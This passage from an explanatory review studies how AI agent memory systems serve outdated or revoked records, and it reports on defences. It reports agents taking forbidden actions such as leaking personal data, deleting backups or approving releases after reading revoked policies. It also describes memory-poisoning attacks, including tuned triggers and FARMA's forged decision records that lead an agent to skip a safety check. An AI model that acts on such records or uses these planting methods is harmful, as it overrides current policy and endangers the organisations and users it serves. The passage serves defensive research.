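Reverts are common in some settings. In unscripted videos of people in their kitchens, Wang and colleagues found that people closed more than half of the cupboards, drawers and fridges they had opened. These videos are weak evidence about company policies, but software teams also go back to an earlier setting or package version when an update causes trouble. Yadav therefore allows an exception for a revert that a trusted source confirms, and warns that a sentence in a retrieved document can't serve as confirmation, since anyone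 could write it.

The guard may also miss re-reads that use different words. The test repeated statements word for word, and MemStrata's comparison of values has been sensitive to capitals and punctuation since the correction. If the guard compares values the same way, it would recognise "one reviewer" but might accept "a single reviewer" as a new value.

### Old reports that arrive late

An old statement can cause the same problem the first time the agent receives it. For example, a colleague may forward the March handbook page in July, when the agent already knows the June rule but has never seen the March one. Murshed tested this with StaleBench, a benchmark of real facts that changed over time. For some facts, the old version arrived after the new one, but each statement kept its correct date.

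One of the memory stores kept whichever version arrived last. When all versions arrived in order, its first search result was current for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 87.5% when the old version arrived late for a tenth of the facts, 72.9% for a quarter, and 48.6% for half. A variant that replaced a record only if the incoming one had a newer date stayed at 97.2%.

Contamination stayed at zero in this test because the store had deleted the current version and kept only the stale one, so the prompts never contained both. The low score, normally a good sign, was misleading here. In Murshed's earlier test, models that saw only the stale version almost never answered correctly.

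Deng and Sinchaisri found the same fault in their own store of personal facts, which also closes an old value when a new one arrives. They measured how often a prompt contained the right value and neither an outdated value nor one belonging to a different person with the same first name. This share fell from 87.7% to 74.7% when they delivered the messages for 30% of the facts out of order. The store still met its formal guarantee of at most one active value per key, but for some keys that value was wrong.

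Their results also show that a stale value does more harm when the current one is missing from the prompt. In one test, some revisions had the wrong key or none. This left outdated values in 18.3% of prompts, usually beside the current ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model repeated an outdated value in only 4.2% of cases. When messages arrived late, fewer prompts (13.3%) contained outdated values, but the current ones were often missing, and the same model repeated an outdated value in 13.3% of cases.

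Yadav's guard would probably not help with a late report. It rejects values that the store has retired, but a store that received B first has never retired A, so A looks like an ordinary update when it first arrives.

Ignoring late documents altogether would lose useful information. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), a paper on evaluating agent memory, includes a test case in which the agent first receives a company's decision about a computing platform, then an evaluation written seven weeks earlier. The evaluation must not overwrite the decision, but it explains why the company rejected two alternatives, and a good memory system should add those reasons to the existing record.

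### When the dates are wrong as well

Sorting by date solves the problem of late arrival if the dates are right. Deng and Sinchaisri restored their original score exactly by sorting updates by their stated times. Murshed tested what happens when dates or arrival order are unreliable. The figures below show how often the first search result was current. "Shuffled" means that Murshed randomly swapped dates or positions among the statements.

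| Method | Everything in order | Dates shuffled | Arrival order shuffled | Both shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last version to arrive | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| Replace only if the date is newer | 0.972 | 0.488 | 0.972 | 0.450 |
| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 0.925 | 0.484 | 0.925 | 0.449 |
| Similarity only | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.464 |

Each method depends on one signal and fails when that signal is wrong. With both signals shuffled, no method does meaningfully better than similarity alone. Complete shuffling is an extreme case, but Murshed lists unreliable logs, imported data and clocks that disagree among the ordinary causes of wrong dates. A developer choosing between these methods needs to know whether the agent's data is more likely to arrive in the wrong order or to have the wrong dates.

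Replaying an old record with a new date should do more harm than random shuffling, although this is an inference that Murshed's experiment did not test. Shuffled signals still favour the current version about half the time, whereas both signals favour the old version if the replayed record arrives last and has the latest date. All three methods that use time would then be likely to put the old value first for that fact. Yadav's re-read test is consistent with this, since sorting by time of storage gave only 6.9% correct answers. Showing dates to the model would probably not help either, because the models that Hu and Ramachandran tested tended to follow an old note with a misleadingly recent date. If the replayed copy keeps its original date, methods that compare dates should still work.

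### When the latest date gives the right answer

Wang and colleagues state exactly when it is safe to choose the record with the latest date. They study interactive video world models, which generate the next picture of a simulated scene after each action by an agent. These models store earlier frames with their capture times. In the paper's example, the agent sees an empty side table from a doorway, puts a pillow on it and looks again from the doorway. It then removes the pillow from across the room and returns to the doorway. The newest frame from the doorway shows the pillow, while an older one shows the table empty, as it is now.

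Their theorem says that choosing the latest date is right in every possible history if, and only if, every record of the current state has a later date than every record of an outdated state. They checked this result with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof uses nothing specific to video, so the condition also applies to an agent's memory records:

- **An ordinary change.** The one-reviewer record has a March date and the two-reviewer record a June date. The condition holds.
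- **A re-read that keeps its original date.** The copy of the old rule still has a March date, so the condition holds.
- **A re-read with a new date.** The copy of the old rule has a September date, later than the current rule's. The condition fails, and the agent chooses the old rule.

A genuine revert shows why the theorem refers to every possible history. If the team returns to one reviewer in September, the store contains two records of the current rule, from March and September, and one record of the outdated rule, from June. The March record breaks the strict condition because it is older than the June record. If the agent sees all three records, it still chooses correctly because the September record has the latest date. But if a search misses the September record, the agent wrongly chooses the June rule because it has the latest date among the remaining records.

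The date that matters is therefore when the content last became true, which may differ from when the system stored it. *LEDGER* (2026), a design for auditable agent memory, calls these valid time and recording time, but treats them as the same and processes sessions in timestamp order. This assumes that no fact is reported late. If an agent reads the March handbook in September and the system extracts its rule, the rule would count as valid from September.

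Wang and colleagues obtain valid times from a log of the agent's own actions. When the agent removes the pillow, their method gives the old frame of the empty table a new date just after that action. With the new dates, one video model showed the current state 62% of the time, up from 36%, in cases where the scene had returned to an earlier state and the agent had not yet seen it again from the same place. The method assumes that only the agent changes the scene and that every return to an earlier state can be identified from the log. An agent that manages releases usually can't rely on these assumptions, because people may change the rules in a meeting that its log doesn't record.

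### How an old record gets a new date

A record can receive a new date without anyone intending to mislead the agent. Imports, summaries and ordinary searches can all have this effect.

A team might import its chat history into a memory layer a second time in September because it is unsure whether the first import worked. If the import keeps the original message dates, a system that sorts by date can still place a rule from March before one from June. If the import replaces those dates with its own, both rules appear to come from September.

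In a store that keeps the last version to arrive, importing the complete history again in order does no lasting harm. The March message briefly restores the old rule, and the June message then replaces it. The old rule stays active if the second import covers only the March conversations, stops before the June message or processes the June message before the March one. Removing exact copies may not prevent this. MemStrata is designed to check for verbatim repetitions, but they still reactivated old values in Yadav's test, possibly because the check compares a statement only with active records.

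**Summaries.** *Generative Agents* (2023) describes simulated characters in a small virtual town, each with a long list of observations as its memory. Periodically, a language model generates questions from a character's 100 most recent memories. The system searches the whole list for memories relevant to those questions, and the model uses them to generate more general conclusions, called reflections. The system stores each reflection as a new memory, with its own creation time and links to the memories behind it, so later reflections can build on earlier ones.

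A reflection written today may therefore rest on an observation from months ago. Similarly, an agent might write a project summary in July that includes the one-reviewer rule from its March notes. A system that selects the memory with the latest date would then choose the summary over the June record of the two-reviewer rule. It would detect the age of the evidence only if it followed the links to the original memories.

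In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents saw the same one-line memory whether or not its source was still valid, so they could not tell from its text or date whether it was stale.

A system can avoid this by marking a summary as invalid when its source changes. Yadav tested whether going back to the source helps, using 40 invented cases in which code had changed since it was summarized. The model answered no questions correctly when it had only the old summary, but answered 39 correctly when it had the current code. Yadav supplied that code directly, so the test didn't measure whether a system would notice the change.

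**Searches.** Some memory systems give each record a recency score that depends on when the agent last used it. In *Generative Agents*, the system adds this score to one for importance and one for relevance, after scaling each to a range from 0 to 1. The recency score before scaling is

recency = 0.995ʰ

where h is the number of hours in the simulated world since a search last returned the memory. Suppose a search returned the one-reviewer rule yesterday, while the two-reviewer rule last appeared a week ago. Their recency scores would be about 0.89 and 0.43. Both rules match a question about releases about equally well, so the difference could put the old rule first. The search would then renew its score again. If searches always returned both rules, neither would gain an advantage, so the effect favours whichever version searches already return more often.

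*MemoryBank* (2023), a memory system for companion chatbots, uses a formula based on a psychological model of forgetting:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how strongly the system retains a memory, t is the time since the memory was last recalled, and S starts at 1. Each time the chatbot recalls the memory, the system adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. If the agent had recalled the one-reviewer rule 19 times, S would be 20, and five days after the last recall, with t measured in days, R would still be about 0.78. A two-reviewer rule stored five days ago and never recalled would have an R of about 0.007. Since the system uses R to decide what to forget, it could lose the new rule first. *MemoryBank* calls its formula exploratory and highly simplified, and its aim was to make a companion's memory seem more natural.

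Both papers date from 2023, and recent accounts differ on how common their approach still is. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) says that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the scoring scheme from *Generative Agents*. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) says that current systems generally treat a search as a look-up that changes nothing in the store. Both descriptions can be true, because a system can combine recency, importance and relevance but calculate recency from the date it created the record.

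*EvolveMem* (2026) bases its recency score on a memory's age, and developers can switch the score off. Searching for an old record doesn't make it look newer, but storing it again might.

Other recent designs do favor memories that the agent uses. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) adopts the *MemoryBank* formula, including the increase in strength after each retrieval. Its tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so they don't show the effect on outdated memories. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory also lasts longer the more often the agent uses it, though each further use adds less. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the *Generative Agents* score for coding agents. It renews a record's recency when the scoring system selects the record, but not when the record enters the prompt automatically. Recency has a weight of only 0.5, compared with 3 for relevance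 and 2 for importance, so renewing it would mainly matter when records otherwise score about the same, as two versions of the same rule are likely to.

*Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory system that runs in a web browser, has an operation that raises confidence in a fact when an agent has "seen or validated" it again. Seeing a rule in an old handbook would therefore raise confidence in it as much as checking that it still applies. Another operation lowers confidence in a fact, but only after the application discovers that the fact is wrong.

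*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recency scores partly because they favour current information when old and new records conflict. Yet its formula measures the time since a record was last used, and the guide notes that frequently used memories stay fresh however old they are. An agent that has consulted the one-reviewer rule before every release since March would therefore give that rule a high recency score, even after the team replaced it.

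## Whether memory systems withhold the records they have retired

MemStrata's searches return only active records, so once it retires a value, the agent no longer reads it. When a new fact contradicts an old one, other memory systems mark the old record as invalid but keep it to preserve the history for audits, a practice that Shen and colleagues call soft revocation. The mark protects the agent only if the search uses it, and some systems' default searches ignore it.

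### Where a revocation gets lost

Graphiti, an open-source memory engine, stores facts as edges, which link people, places and things in a graph. According to its documentation page *Temporal Model*, when a language model finds that a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti keeps the old edge in the graph. It sets that edge's `invalid_at` field to the time when the new fact became true and its `expired_at` field to the current time.

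Shen and colleagues tested whether such marks keep a revoked policy away from an agent in Graphiti, Mem0, LangMem (LangChain's memory library), cognee (an engine that turns documents into a graph) and the Community Edition of Zep, which runs on Graphiti's engine. Each of their nine scenarios paired a revoked record that permitted an action with a current policy that forbade it. The revoked record was a policy, such as the one-reviewer rule, in eight scenarios and a stored instruction to grant access in the ninth.

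They loaded the records in two ways. With direct insertion, they wrote both records in the system's own format, including the revocation mark if the system had one. With indirect insertion, they supplied ordinary text saying that the policy had changed, and the system had to infer that the old one no longer applied. They then asked an ordinary question and passed only the text of the search results to an agent, leaving out their dates and status.

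The revocation could get lost at three points:

- **The system never records it.** When they had only plain text to work from, Mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both policies in all nine scenarios and never marked the old one as revoked.
- **The system records it but hides it from the application.** Zep's Community Edition recorded a revocation in six of the nine scenarios. Its search results left out the status, so an application had nothing to filter by.
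- **The application can see it, but the search ignores it.** Graphiti's default search returned revoked records along with their status. Mem0 did the same once the researchers switched on an option to include expired memories.

Graphiti can also fail to record a revocation. When it had to extract revocations from text, it recorded them in only four scenarios.

No system enforced revocation in every case, as the paper concludes, but its abstract is too strong in stating that none enforces it by default. With direct insertion, Mem0's default search left out the expired policy, and no agent took the forbidden action in 810 trials. LangMem and cognee also kept the old policy from the agent, but by deleting it, which loses the history.

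Mem0's protection also depends on an expiry date. According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, a record without a date never expires, and the search treats an unreadable date as not yet reached. Since automatic extraction only adds records, the application itself would have to put an expiry date on the March rule.

### How often agents followed the revoked policy

Shen and colleagues measured the store and the model separately. The exposure rate is the share of scenario-model pairs in which the default search returned the revoked record. The unsafe-action rate is the share of trials in which the agent chose the forbidden action. They relate the two as follows:

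unsafe-action rate = exposure rate × unsafe-action rate when exposed

This holds only if agents never choose the forbidden action without seeing the revoked record. In 2,430 trials with clean prompts, none did.

Nine models made each decision ten times, for 810 trials per system. The main results come from direct insertion into Graphiti and into Mem0 with expired memories included, because the researchers could confirm in those tests that the revoked record was marked as retired. Both systems returned the revoked record in every scenario and ranked it first. The researchers attribute the ranking to the wording of the revoked policies, which tended to be more absolute, such as one to roll back immediately on any failure.

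Agents took the forbidden action in 44.2% of trials with Graphiti and 42.1% with Mem0. When Mem0's search included expired memories instead of excluding them, 39 of the 81 scenario-model pairs went from safe to unsafe and none went from unsafe to safe. The stored data was the same in both settings, which is good evidence that the search caused the forbidden actions.

Every model was affected. The table combines both systems and also shows two defences discussed below.

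| Model | Tier | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Flagship | 33.3% | 26.7% | 12.2% |
| Grok-4 | Flagship | 52.2% | 47.8% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Flagship | 58.9% | 50.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | Efficient | 55.6% | 43.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Efficient | 60.0% | 46.1% | 9.4% |
| Grok-4-Fast | Efficient | 15.0% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
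| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Open-weight | 38.9% | 43.3% | 34.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Open-weight | 41.1% | 33.9% | 5.6% |

The flagship models averaged 48.1%, the efficient ones 43.5% and the open-weight ones 37.8%, so using a more capable tier gave no protection. Better reasoning may not help much because the prompt contains two contradictory policies and nothing that identifies the current one.

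Results varied more between scenarios than between models. In four scenarios, the system prompt contained no safety rule about the action, and agents took the forbidden action in 81.0% of trials. The rate was 94.4% for sending personal data to outside vendors, 87.8% for rolling back a production system, 77.8% for approving a release with one reviewer and 63.9% for following the stored instruction to grant access. Choosing between the two policies at random would have produced a rate of 50%. The revoked record was always the more permissive one, so the study can't distinguish a preference for old policies from a preference for permissive ones.

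In the other five scenarios, the system prompt explicitly forbade the action, and the failure rate was 12.9%. Most of these failures came from a revoked policy of deleting all backups after a suspected breach, which agents followed in 46.1% of trials. The prompt's rule against this was the only one with an exception, and the revoked policy was the only one worded as taking precedence. Either difference might explain the higher rate. Across the other four scenarios, the failure rate was 4.6%, ranging from 13.9% for reading out full card numbers to zero for deleting audit logs.

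These low rates don't show that a safety rule works. The researchers never ran the same scenario with and without its rule, and models may refuse to delete audit logs regardless of the prompt.

### Warnings, output filters and search filters

The simplest and most effective defence was a search filter that excluded records marked as revoked. With it, agents took no forbidden action in 1,620 trials. The filter works only if the system has recorded the revocation and makes it visible to the application, and if the application applies the filter to every search.

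A warning in the prompt to disregard superseded facts reduced the unsafe-action rate only from 43.1% to 37.2%. The warning did not specify which policy it referred to, and Gemma did slightly worse with the warning than without it.

The output filter blocked the agent's chosen action if it conflicted with current policy. This reduced the rate to 18.1%, but in the test the filter had the text of the revoked policies, which a filter in a working product would not have. A provenance check would pass both the revoked and the current policy, since the organisation wrote both.

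### A guard between the store and the agent

For applications that can't rely on the store, Shen and colleagues built a guard that examines search results before the agent reads them. It uses the store's revocation marks where they exist and otherwise looks for contradictions in the text. Two records count as being about the same subject if their content words overlap enough:

overlap = number of shared content words ÷ number of content words in the shorter record

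The guard then works as follows:

1. It withholds every record that the store has marked as revoked. If the mark is an expiry date, the date must have passed.
2. It sorts the remaining records from newest to oldest, with undated ones last.
3. It compares each record with those it has already kept. Two records conflict if their overlap is at least 0.45 and they also show a sign of opposition: a pair of antonyms, numbers with none in common, or a different count of negative words.
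4. If the dates show which record is older, it withholds that one. Otherwise it keeps both and reports the conflict. It stops withholding records for conflicts once it has withheld 60% of the results, since so many apparent conflicts probably mean that the test is at fault.
5. It returns the withheld records separately, with reasons, and deletes nothing from the store.

Suppose the release rules read "One reviewer may approve a release" and "A release needs two reviewers". Each rule has four content words, and two of them appear in both rules, so the overlap is 0.5. If the guard recognises "one" and "two" as numbers, it finds a conflict and withholds the March rule.

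The same calculation can give wrong results. The guard would miss the contradiction between the two-reviewer rule and "A single approval is enough to ship" because they share no content words. It would treat "Reviewers need three days' notice of a release" as conflicting with the rule, because the two share three words and contain different numbers. It would then withhold the older one, even though both apply.

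An earlier version of the guard treated whichever undated record ranked higher in the search results as the newer one. With a store that supplied no dates or status, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%. The guard therefore no longer chooses between undated records.

With direct insertion, the guard prevented every forbidden action, but this was almost certain because it read the same marks as the search filter. Indirect insertion was a better test of its ability to find contradictions:

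| System | Forbidden actions without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Zep | 364 of 810 | 315 of 810 |
| Graphiti | 81 of 810 | 83 of 810 |
| cognee | 44 of 810 | 53 of 810 |
| Mem0, expired memories included or excluded | 24 and 5 of 810 | 0 and 0 of 810 |

The Mem0 figures without the guard come from trials with the search filter on, though the filter had no marks to act on. The guard removed the few remaining failures on Mem0, helped a little on Zep and made cognee slightly worse. Zep had split individual policies into several facts and revoked only some of those facts. The guard caught four of the 14 revoked facts.

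It also withheld records that were still valid, 22 of 132 across all the systems in the indirect tests and none in the direct ones. The unsafe-action rate doesn't fully reflect these errors. The current policy forbade the action in every scenario, so an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score.

The guard would also be vulnerable to a replay with a new date, although the researchers didn't test this. If an agent saved the March rule again in September, the guard would withhold the June rule as the older of the two.

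### When the agent saves its own decision

The search filter was completely effective in trials where the agent made one decision and stored nothing. Agents with memory often record their decisions, and those records aren't marked as revoked. To test this on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues let one agent make a decision, saved that decision, and gave related tasks to new agents.

The researchers considered only runs in which the first agent had followed the revoked policy. When they wrote that agent's decision into the store as an explicit record, the new agents took the forbidden action in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs at three later steps. The search filter, which was on throughout, removed the revoked policy but not the decision based on it.

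The effect was much smaller when the decisions went through Graphiti's ordinary extraction. Graphiti stored only 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded, so 22 remained active. With the filter on, the forbidden action occurred in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs at the later steps. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions is closer to the first case.

A second agent may not catch the mistake if it searches the same store. In another experiment, one agent carried out a task, a reviewer answered a separately worded question about what the policy required, and a planner considered the next request. The default search returned the revoked record to all three in every run. When the first agent chose the forbidden action, the reviewer also chose it in 96.3% of runs, or 81.7% if the first agent had not saved its decision. Each run seems to have used one model for all three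 roles, which would also have raised agreement. Filtering every search eliminated the forbidden actions.

In the main test, agents only had to choose an action from a list, which is easier than carrying it out. The researchers therefore gave agents imitation tools, including a file reader and a command shell, in four further scenarios with 360 runs per defence. Without a defence, agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs, well below the rate at which they chose forbidden actions in the main test. In nine runs, a secret token reached a report or an outside channel. The search filter and the guard each reduced dangerous tool use to 2.2% of runs and prevented the leaks.

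A guardrail on the tools did not change the 17.2% figure. It refused shell commands in only nine runs, because the revoked policy mostly led agents to take actions that the guardrail didn't classify as dangerous.

### Tests with facts that really changed

These experiments used invented policies, but Murshed ran Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem on 150 of the real changing facts in StaleBench. A fourth method, ERASE, had no fixed release, so Murshed rebuilt it from its published description. When a new statement arrives, ERASE retrieves the five most similar stored facts, and a language model keeps, rewrites or deletes each one.

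The table shows how often the text of the first search result gave only the current value, how often the top five results contained both current and outdated values, and how often Qwen2.5-14B then answered correctly. The model in brackets decided how to update the store.

| System | First result current | Both versions in top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search only | 0.460 | 0.973 | 0.573 |
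| Mem0 2.0.11 (Qwen2.5) | 0.480 | 0.947 | 0.627 |
| Mem0 0.1.118 (Qwen2.5) | 0.573 | 0.593 | 0.720 |
| Graphiti as installed (Qwen2.5) | 0.347 | 0.947 | 0.593 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first (Qwen2.5) | 0.833 | 0.120 | 0.893 |
| LangMem (Qwen2.5) | 0.773 | 0.173 | 0.833 |
| LangMem (GLM-4.6) | 0.147 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| ERASE (Qwen2.5) | 0.860 | 0.100 | 0.867 |
| ERASE (GLM-4.6) | 0.953 | 0.060 | 0.980 |

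Graphiti retired most of the outdated facts when it stored the new ones. It invalidated 157 edges, and the data contained 179 replacements. But its default search ranked an invalidated edge above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions and found the current value less often than plain similarity search. When Murshed moved the valid edges to the top without changing the store, the score rose from 0.347 to 0.833. This supports Shen and colleagues' finding with different data and a different measure. Graphiti also seems to detect changes more reliably in the short, uniform sentences used here than in policy text, where it recorded four of nine revocations.

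**Mem0** changed between the two releases. In 0.1.118, a language model compares each new statement with similar memories and can update or delete them. Version 2.0.11 only adds records, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories. The older release still left many outdated values in place. With Qwen2.5 making the decisions, it sometimes marked a memory as updated without changing its text, and for 84 of the 150 questions the search returned such a memory with the old value. GLM-4.6 rewrote the text, but only after Murshed replaced Mem0's standard extraction prompt. The standard prompt asks for facts about the user, and GLM-4.6 followed it so literally that it extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements.

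**LangMem** did worse with the larger model, GLM-4.6, which combined a person's successive employers or teams into a single chronology, so the first result rarely gave only the current value. About a quarter of the first results also included a year after 2020, when the benchmark's data ends, because the model had added its own knowledge to the store. Some of this knowledge was about events that no statement had mentioned.

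ERASE with GLM-4.6 gave the best results, but a method that deletes old facts can delete the wrong ones. With Qwen2.5, ERASE removed facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. The search results then contained no version of 13.3% of the facts. A store that only marks records as invalid can recover from such a mistake.

All four did worse when later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". With valid facts first, Graphiti's score fell from 0.833 to 0.640, and the score for ERASE with GLM-4.6 fell from 0.953 to 0.713. Murshed calls this comparison the narrowest evidence in the paper, since it covers 150 facts and one answering model. The facts also arrived in the order they became true, so the tests don't show how these systems handle late or repeated statements.

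### What the products do now

Returning old facts was partly a design choice. In a blog post about Graphiti, Zep describes rewriting a retired fact so that "Maria works as a junior manager" becomes a statement that she held that job until her promotion. Search results would then read as a history. But in Murshed's test, the edges' text stayed close to the original statements, so a retired fact could still read as a current one. In both studies, the default search still returned outdated facts, although Zep's website describes them as "preserved as history, removed from current state".

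Graphiti's search filters by validity dates only if the developer sets those filters, according to its reference documentation. For Zep's hosted service, *Searching the Graph* likewise lists date filters as an option for fact searches and mentions no default that excludes invalidated facts. According to Zep's *Facts*, the block of text that the hosted service prepares for the model includes the dates between which each fact held, a protection the Community Edition lacked. Those dates should help the model, as years did in Murshed's earlier test, unless a developer runs a search and passes on only the text of each fact.

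Mem0 relies mainly on ranking. According to its migration guide, the search should place current information first. In Murshed's test of version 2.0.11, it did so for slightly under half of the questions. In May 2026, Mem0 added time-aware ranking to its hosted platform, along with an optional setting that ranks recently used memories higher. The test didn't cover the time-aware ranking, and neither feature removes outdated records from the store.

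The hosted platform also links each memory to the older ones it replaced, and developers can limit a search to the latest versions. Deleting a memory removes only that memory by default, so the version it replaced can reappear in searches. A Mem0 release added an option to delete the older versions too.

Mem0's release notes for versions 2.0.12 to 2.2.1 don't list a return of automatic updates or deletions, and Zep's changelog lists no recent change to how searches treat invalidated facts. Neither document mentions the two studies.

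## How copies of one memory gain weight

In most of the experiments so far, one outdated record competed with one current record. But a memory store may contain many copies of the outdated record, because the agent saved it again, a team imported the same chat history twice, or an attacker added more. The copies contain no new information, but they can push the current record out of the search results. They can also look like independent confirmation, or make an old practice look well established.

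### Copies fill the search results

Suppose the release agent's application uses top-k retrieval with k = 5. The store contains one record of the current two-reviewer rule and several copies of the old one-reviewer rule, each of which matches the engineer's question slightly better. With four copies, the current rule ranks fifth, and the model receives both versions. A fifth copy moves the current rule to sixth, and the model receives only the old one, even though nobody has deleted or altered the June record. In Murshed's tests, models given only the stale version almost never gave the current value, so the fifth copy could do more harm than the fourth.

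Verbatim copies all get the same similarity score, so they rank together, either above the current rule or below it. Reworded copies get different scores, so at least some of them are more likely to match a given question well.

Two papers from 2026, both called *MemPoison*, measured how planted records compete with genuine ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested an attack that uses ordinary conversation to plant a false statement containing a trigger, a phrase tuned so that later questions containing it bring up the statement. With 8,000 genuine records in the store, a single planted record usually ranked first, and with two or more, a planted record always did. Two older attacks, whose text was less well adapted to the search, needed more planted records to rank as highly. An old rule that an agent happens to save again is not tuned to the search, so the number of copies probably matters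 more for it than for the tuned attack.

MINJA, one of the older attacks, also shows that extra records can harm users who aren't the target. Its planted records resembled genuine ones and appeared in answers to ordinary questions. Accuracy on those questions was about 0.5 with one planted record and below 0.2 with four. The records contained false reasoning, which caused part of the damage, but the drop from one record to four shows the effect of adding more.

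### Larger result lists and larger stores

A developer might raise k so that the current rule gets back into the results. Wang and colleagues planted five records and varied k. The less carefully tuned attacks succeeded more often as k rose to about five, then less often beyond that, because all the additional results were genuine. This suggests that the balance between planted and genuine records matters, as well as whether a planted record is present. The carefully tuned attack succeeded every time at every value of k, so a longer list is not a dependable defence.

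*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases in which an agent first stores misleading content and later performs a task that the content could affect. The share of answers that followed the misleading content rose with k, most steeply when the attacker had split a false conclusion among several harmless-looking records. These split attacks worked only if the search returned all the pieces.

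The two results are compatible. When an attacker splits a message across several records, a longer list of search results helps to collect the pieces. Each copy of the old rule, however, states it in full, and once the search has returned every copy, a longer list can only add other records. The results for the less carefully tuned attacks therefore apply more closely to duplicates, although neither team tested copies of a genuine record.

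Studies also appear to disagree on whether planted records lose influence as the store grows. Wang and colleagues increased the genuine records from 1,000 to 7,000, and their single planted record still ranked first for more than 95% of the questions containing the trigger. But when Gao and colleagues increased the history in two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, from 50 records to 500, the share of answers that followed planted content fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%.

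A likely reason is the wording of the planted text. The tuned trigger was designed to resemble nothing else in the store, so extra records didn't compete with it. Gao and colleagues used natural sentences, and about a tenth of the records they added came from the same field. But the larger history also lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points on tasks without an attack, because useful memories faced the same competition. Adding thousands of notes about other subjects wouldn't separate the two release rules, and adding notes about releases could hide both.

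The search method had a larger effect in one of their comparisons. With 500 records in Mem0, about 21% of answers followed the planted content when the search compared only meanings, and roughly 40% did when it also matched keywords. The meaning-only search also gave higher accuracy when there was no attack.

### Counting one report five times

If the current rule does reach the prompt, copies of the old one may still outweigh it. Suppose that an agent has reason to think there is a 20% chance that one reviewer is enough. It then finds a record that says so, and such a record is three times as likely to exist if the rule holds as if it doesn't. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply odds:

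odds before × strength of the evidence = odds after

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. If the agent finds five such records and treats them as independent, it multiplies by 3 five times:

0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75

If the five records are independent, the probability that the rule still holds is 98%. If all five are copies of one record, the probability stays at 43%, because the first copy already provides all the evidence in the original and the others would exist whether or not the rule still held.

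The same mistake can overturn stronger evidence. In the last column below, the agent also finds the June record, which favours the two-reviewer rule by 10 to 1.

| Copies of the old rule | Confidence in the old rule if the agent treats them as independent | The same, after also reading the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 7% |
| 2 | 69% | 18% |
| 3 | 87% | 40% |
| 4 | 95% | 67% |
| 5 | 98% | 86% |

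The correct figures are 43% and 7% in every row. The June record is much better evidence than any one copy, but four copies are enough to outweigh it.

Counting each record separately would be right if five people had each checked the rule that morning. It depends on each record having its own source, which the text alone may not show. A colleague who rephrases the handbook adds no new evidence, even though the wording is new. Truth discovery, the study of how to find correct values in conflicting sources, has the same problem with websites that copy from one another. A simple vote can favour an error that many sites copied, so some methods estimate who copied from whom and give copied values less weight.

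Some memory layers, such as MemStrata and *Zengram-Lite*, explicitly treat repetition as support for a record. A language model that reads five copies of a record in a prompt doesn't do this explicitly, so experiments are needed to determine whether repetition sways it.

### Whether models believe repeated statements

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive biases in language models, cites a review that estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation across many experiments. The effect can occur even when the statement contradicts what people already know.

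*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four small language models for the same effect. Each model played a social media user and read five short news feeds with four posts each. One post appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated post and three new claims on a scale from 1 to 7. In separate runs, it rated how true, important, positive or interesting they were. The runs produced 336,000 ratings of 100 statements.

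The extra ratings helped to distinguish belief from familiarity. If repetition raises only the truth rating, the model may be treating repetition as evidence. If it raises every rating, the model may simply be favouring what it has seen. The four models behaved differently:

- **Gemma-3-4b** showed an effect specific to truth.
- **Qwen2.5-7B** rated repeated statements higher on all four scales.
- **Llama-3.1-8B** rated them as slightly more true but lower on other scales.
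- **GPT-5-nano** rated them as no more true, and was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

In the three models with an effect on truth, statements that had seemed doubtful gained more than those that had already seemed true. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made almost no difference. An earlier experiment, which supplied the 100 statements, used an OpenAI model that is no longer available and found an effect on truth only. The newer results show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

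The experiment is only indirect evidence about duplicates in memory. It compared statements that a model had read five times with statements it had never read, so the first reading might account for the whole difference. A test of duplicates would compare one copy with five. The models had also commented on and reshared posts, and a model may rate a claim higher after sharing it. The experiment also ran in one continuous prompt, without a memory store, and no record contradicted the repeated claim. Developers therefore can't assume that repetition has no effect on a model, or that it sways every model.

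### A forged track record

Repetition may be more persuasive when the records describe the agent's own past actions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* tests an attack called FARMA, which plants false records of past decisions. These records, which contain no instructions, describe a safety check as already completed at an earlier stage, so the agent concludes that it can skip the check.

The attacker first plants three forged decision records, then adds ten more, one at a time. In each new record, the attacker claims that the decision agrees with all the previous cases and gives their number, so the tenth refers to 12 earlier cases, none of which took place. The attacker saves each of the ten later records in both the agent's log of its reasoning and its general memory, so the agent's memory gains 23 entries in total.

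According to the paper, the additional records serve three purposes. They make a search more likely to return a forgery. They make the forged version the majority, which defeats defences that look for outliers. And they give the agent a long precedent, which may persuade it when a single record would not.

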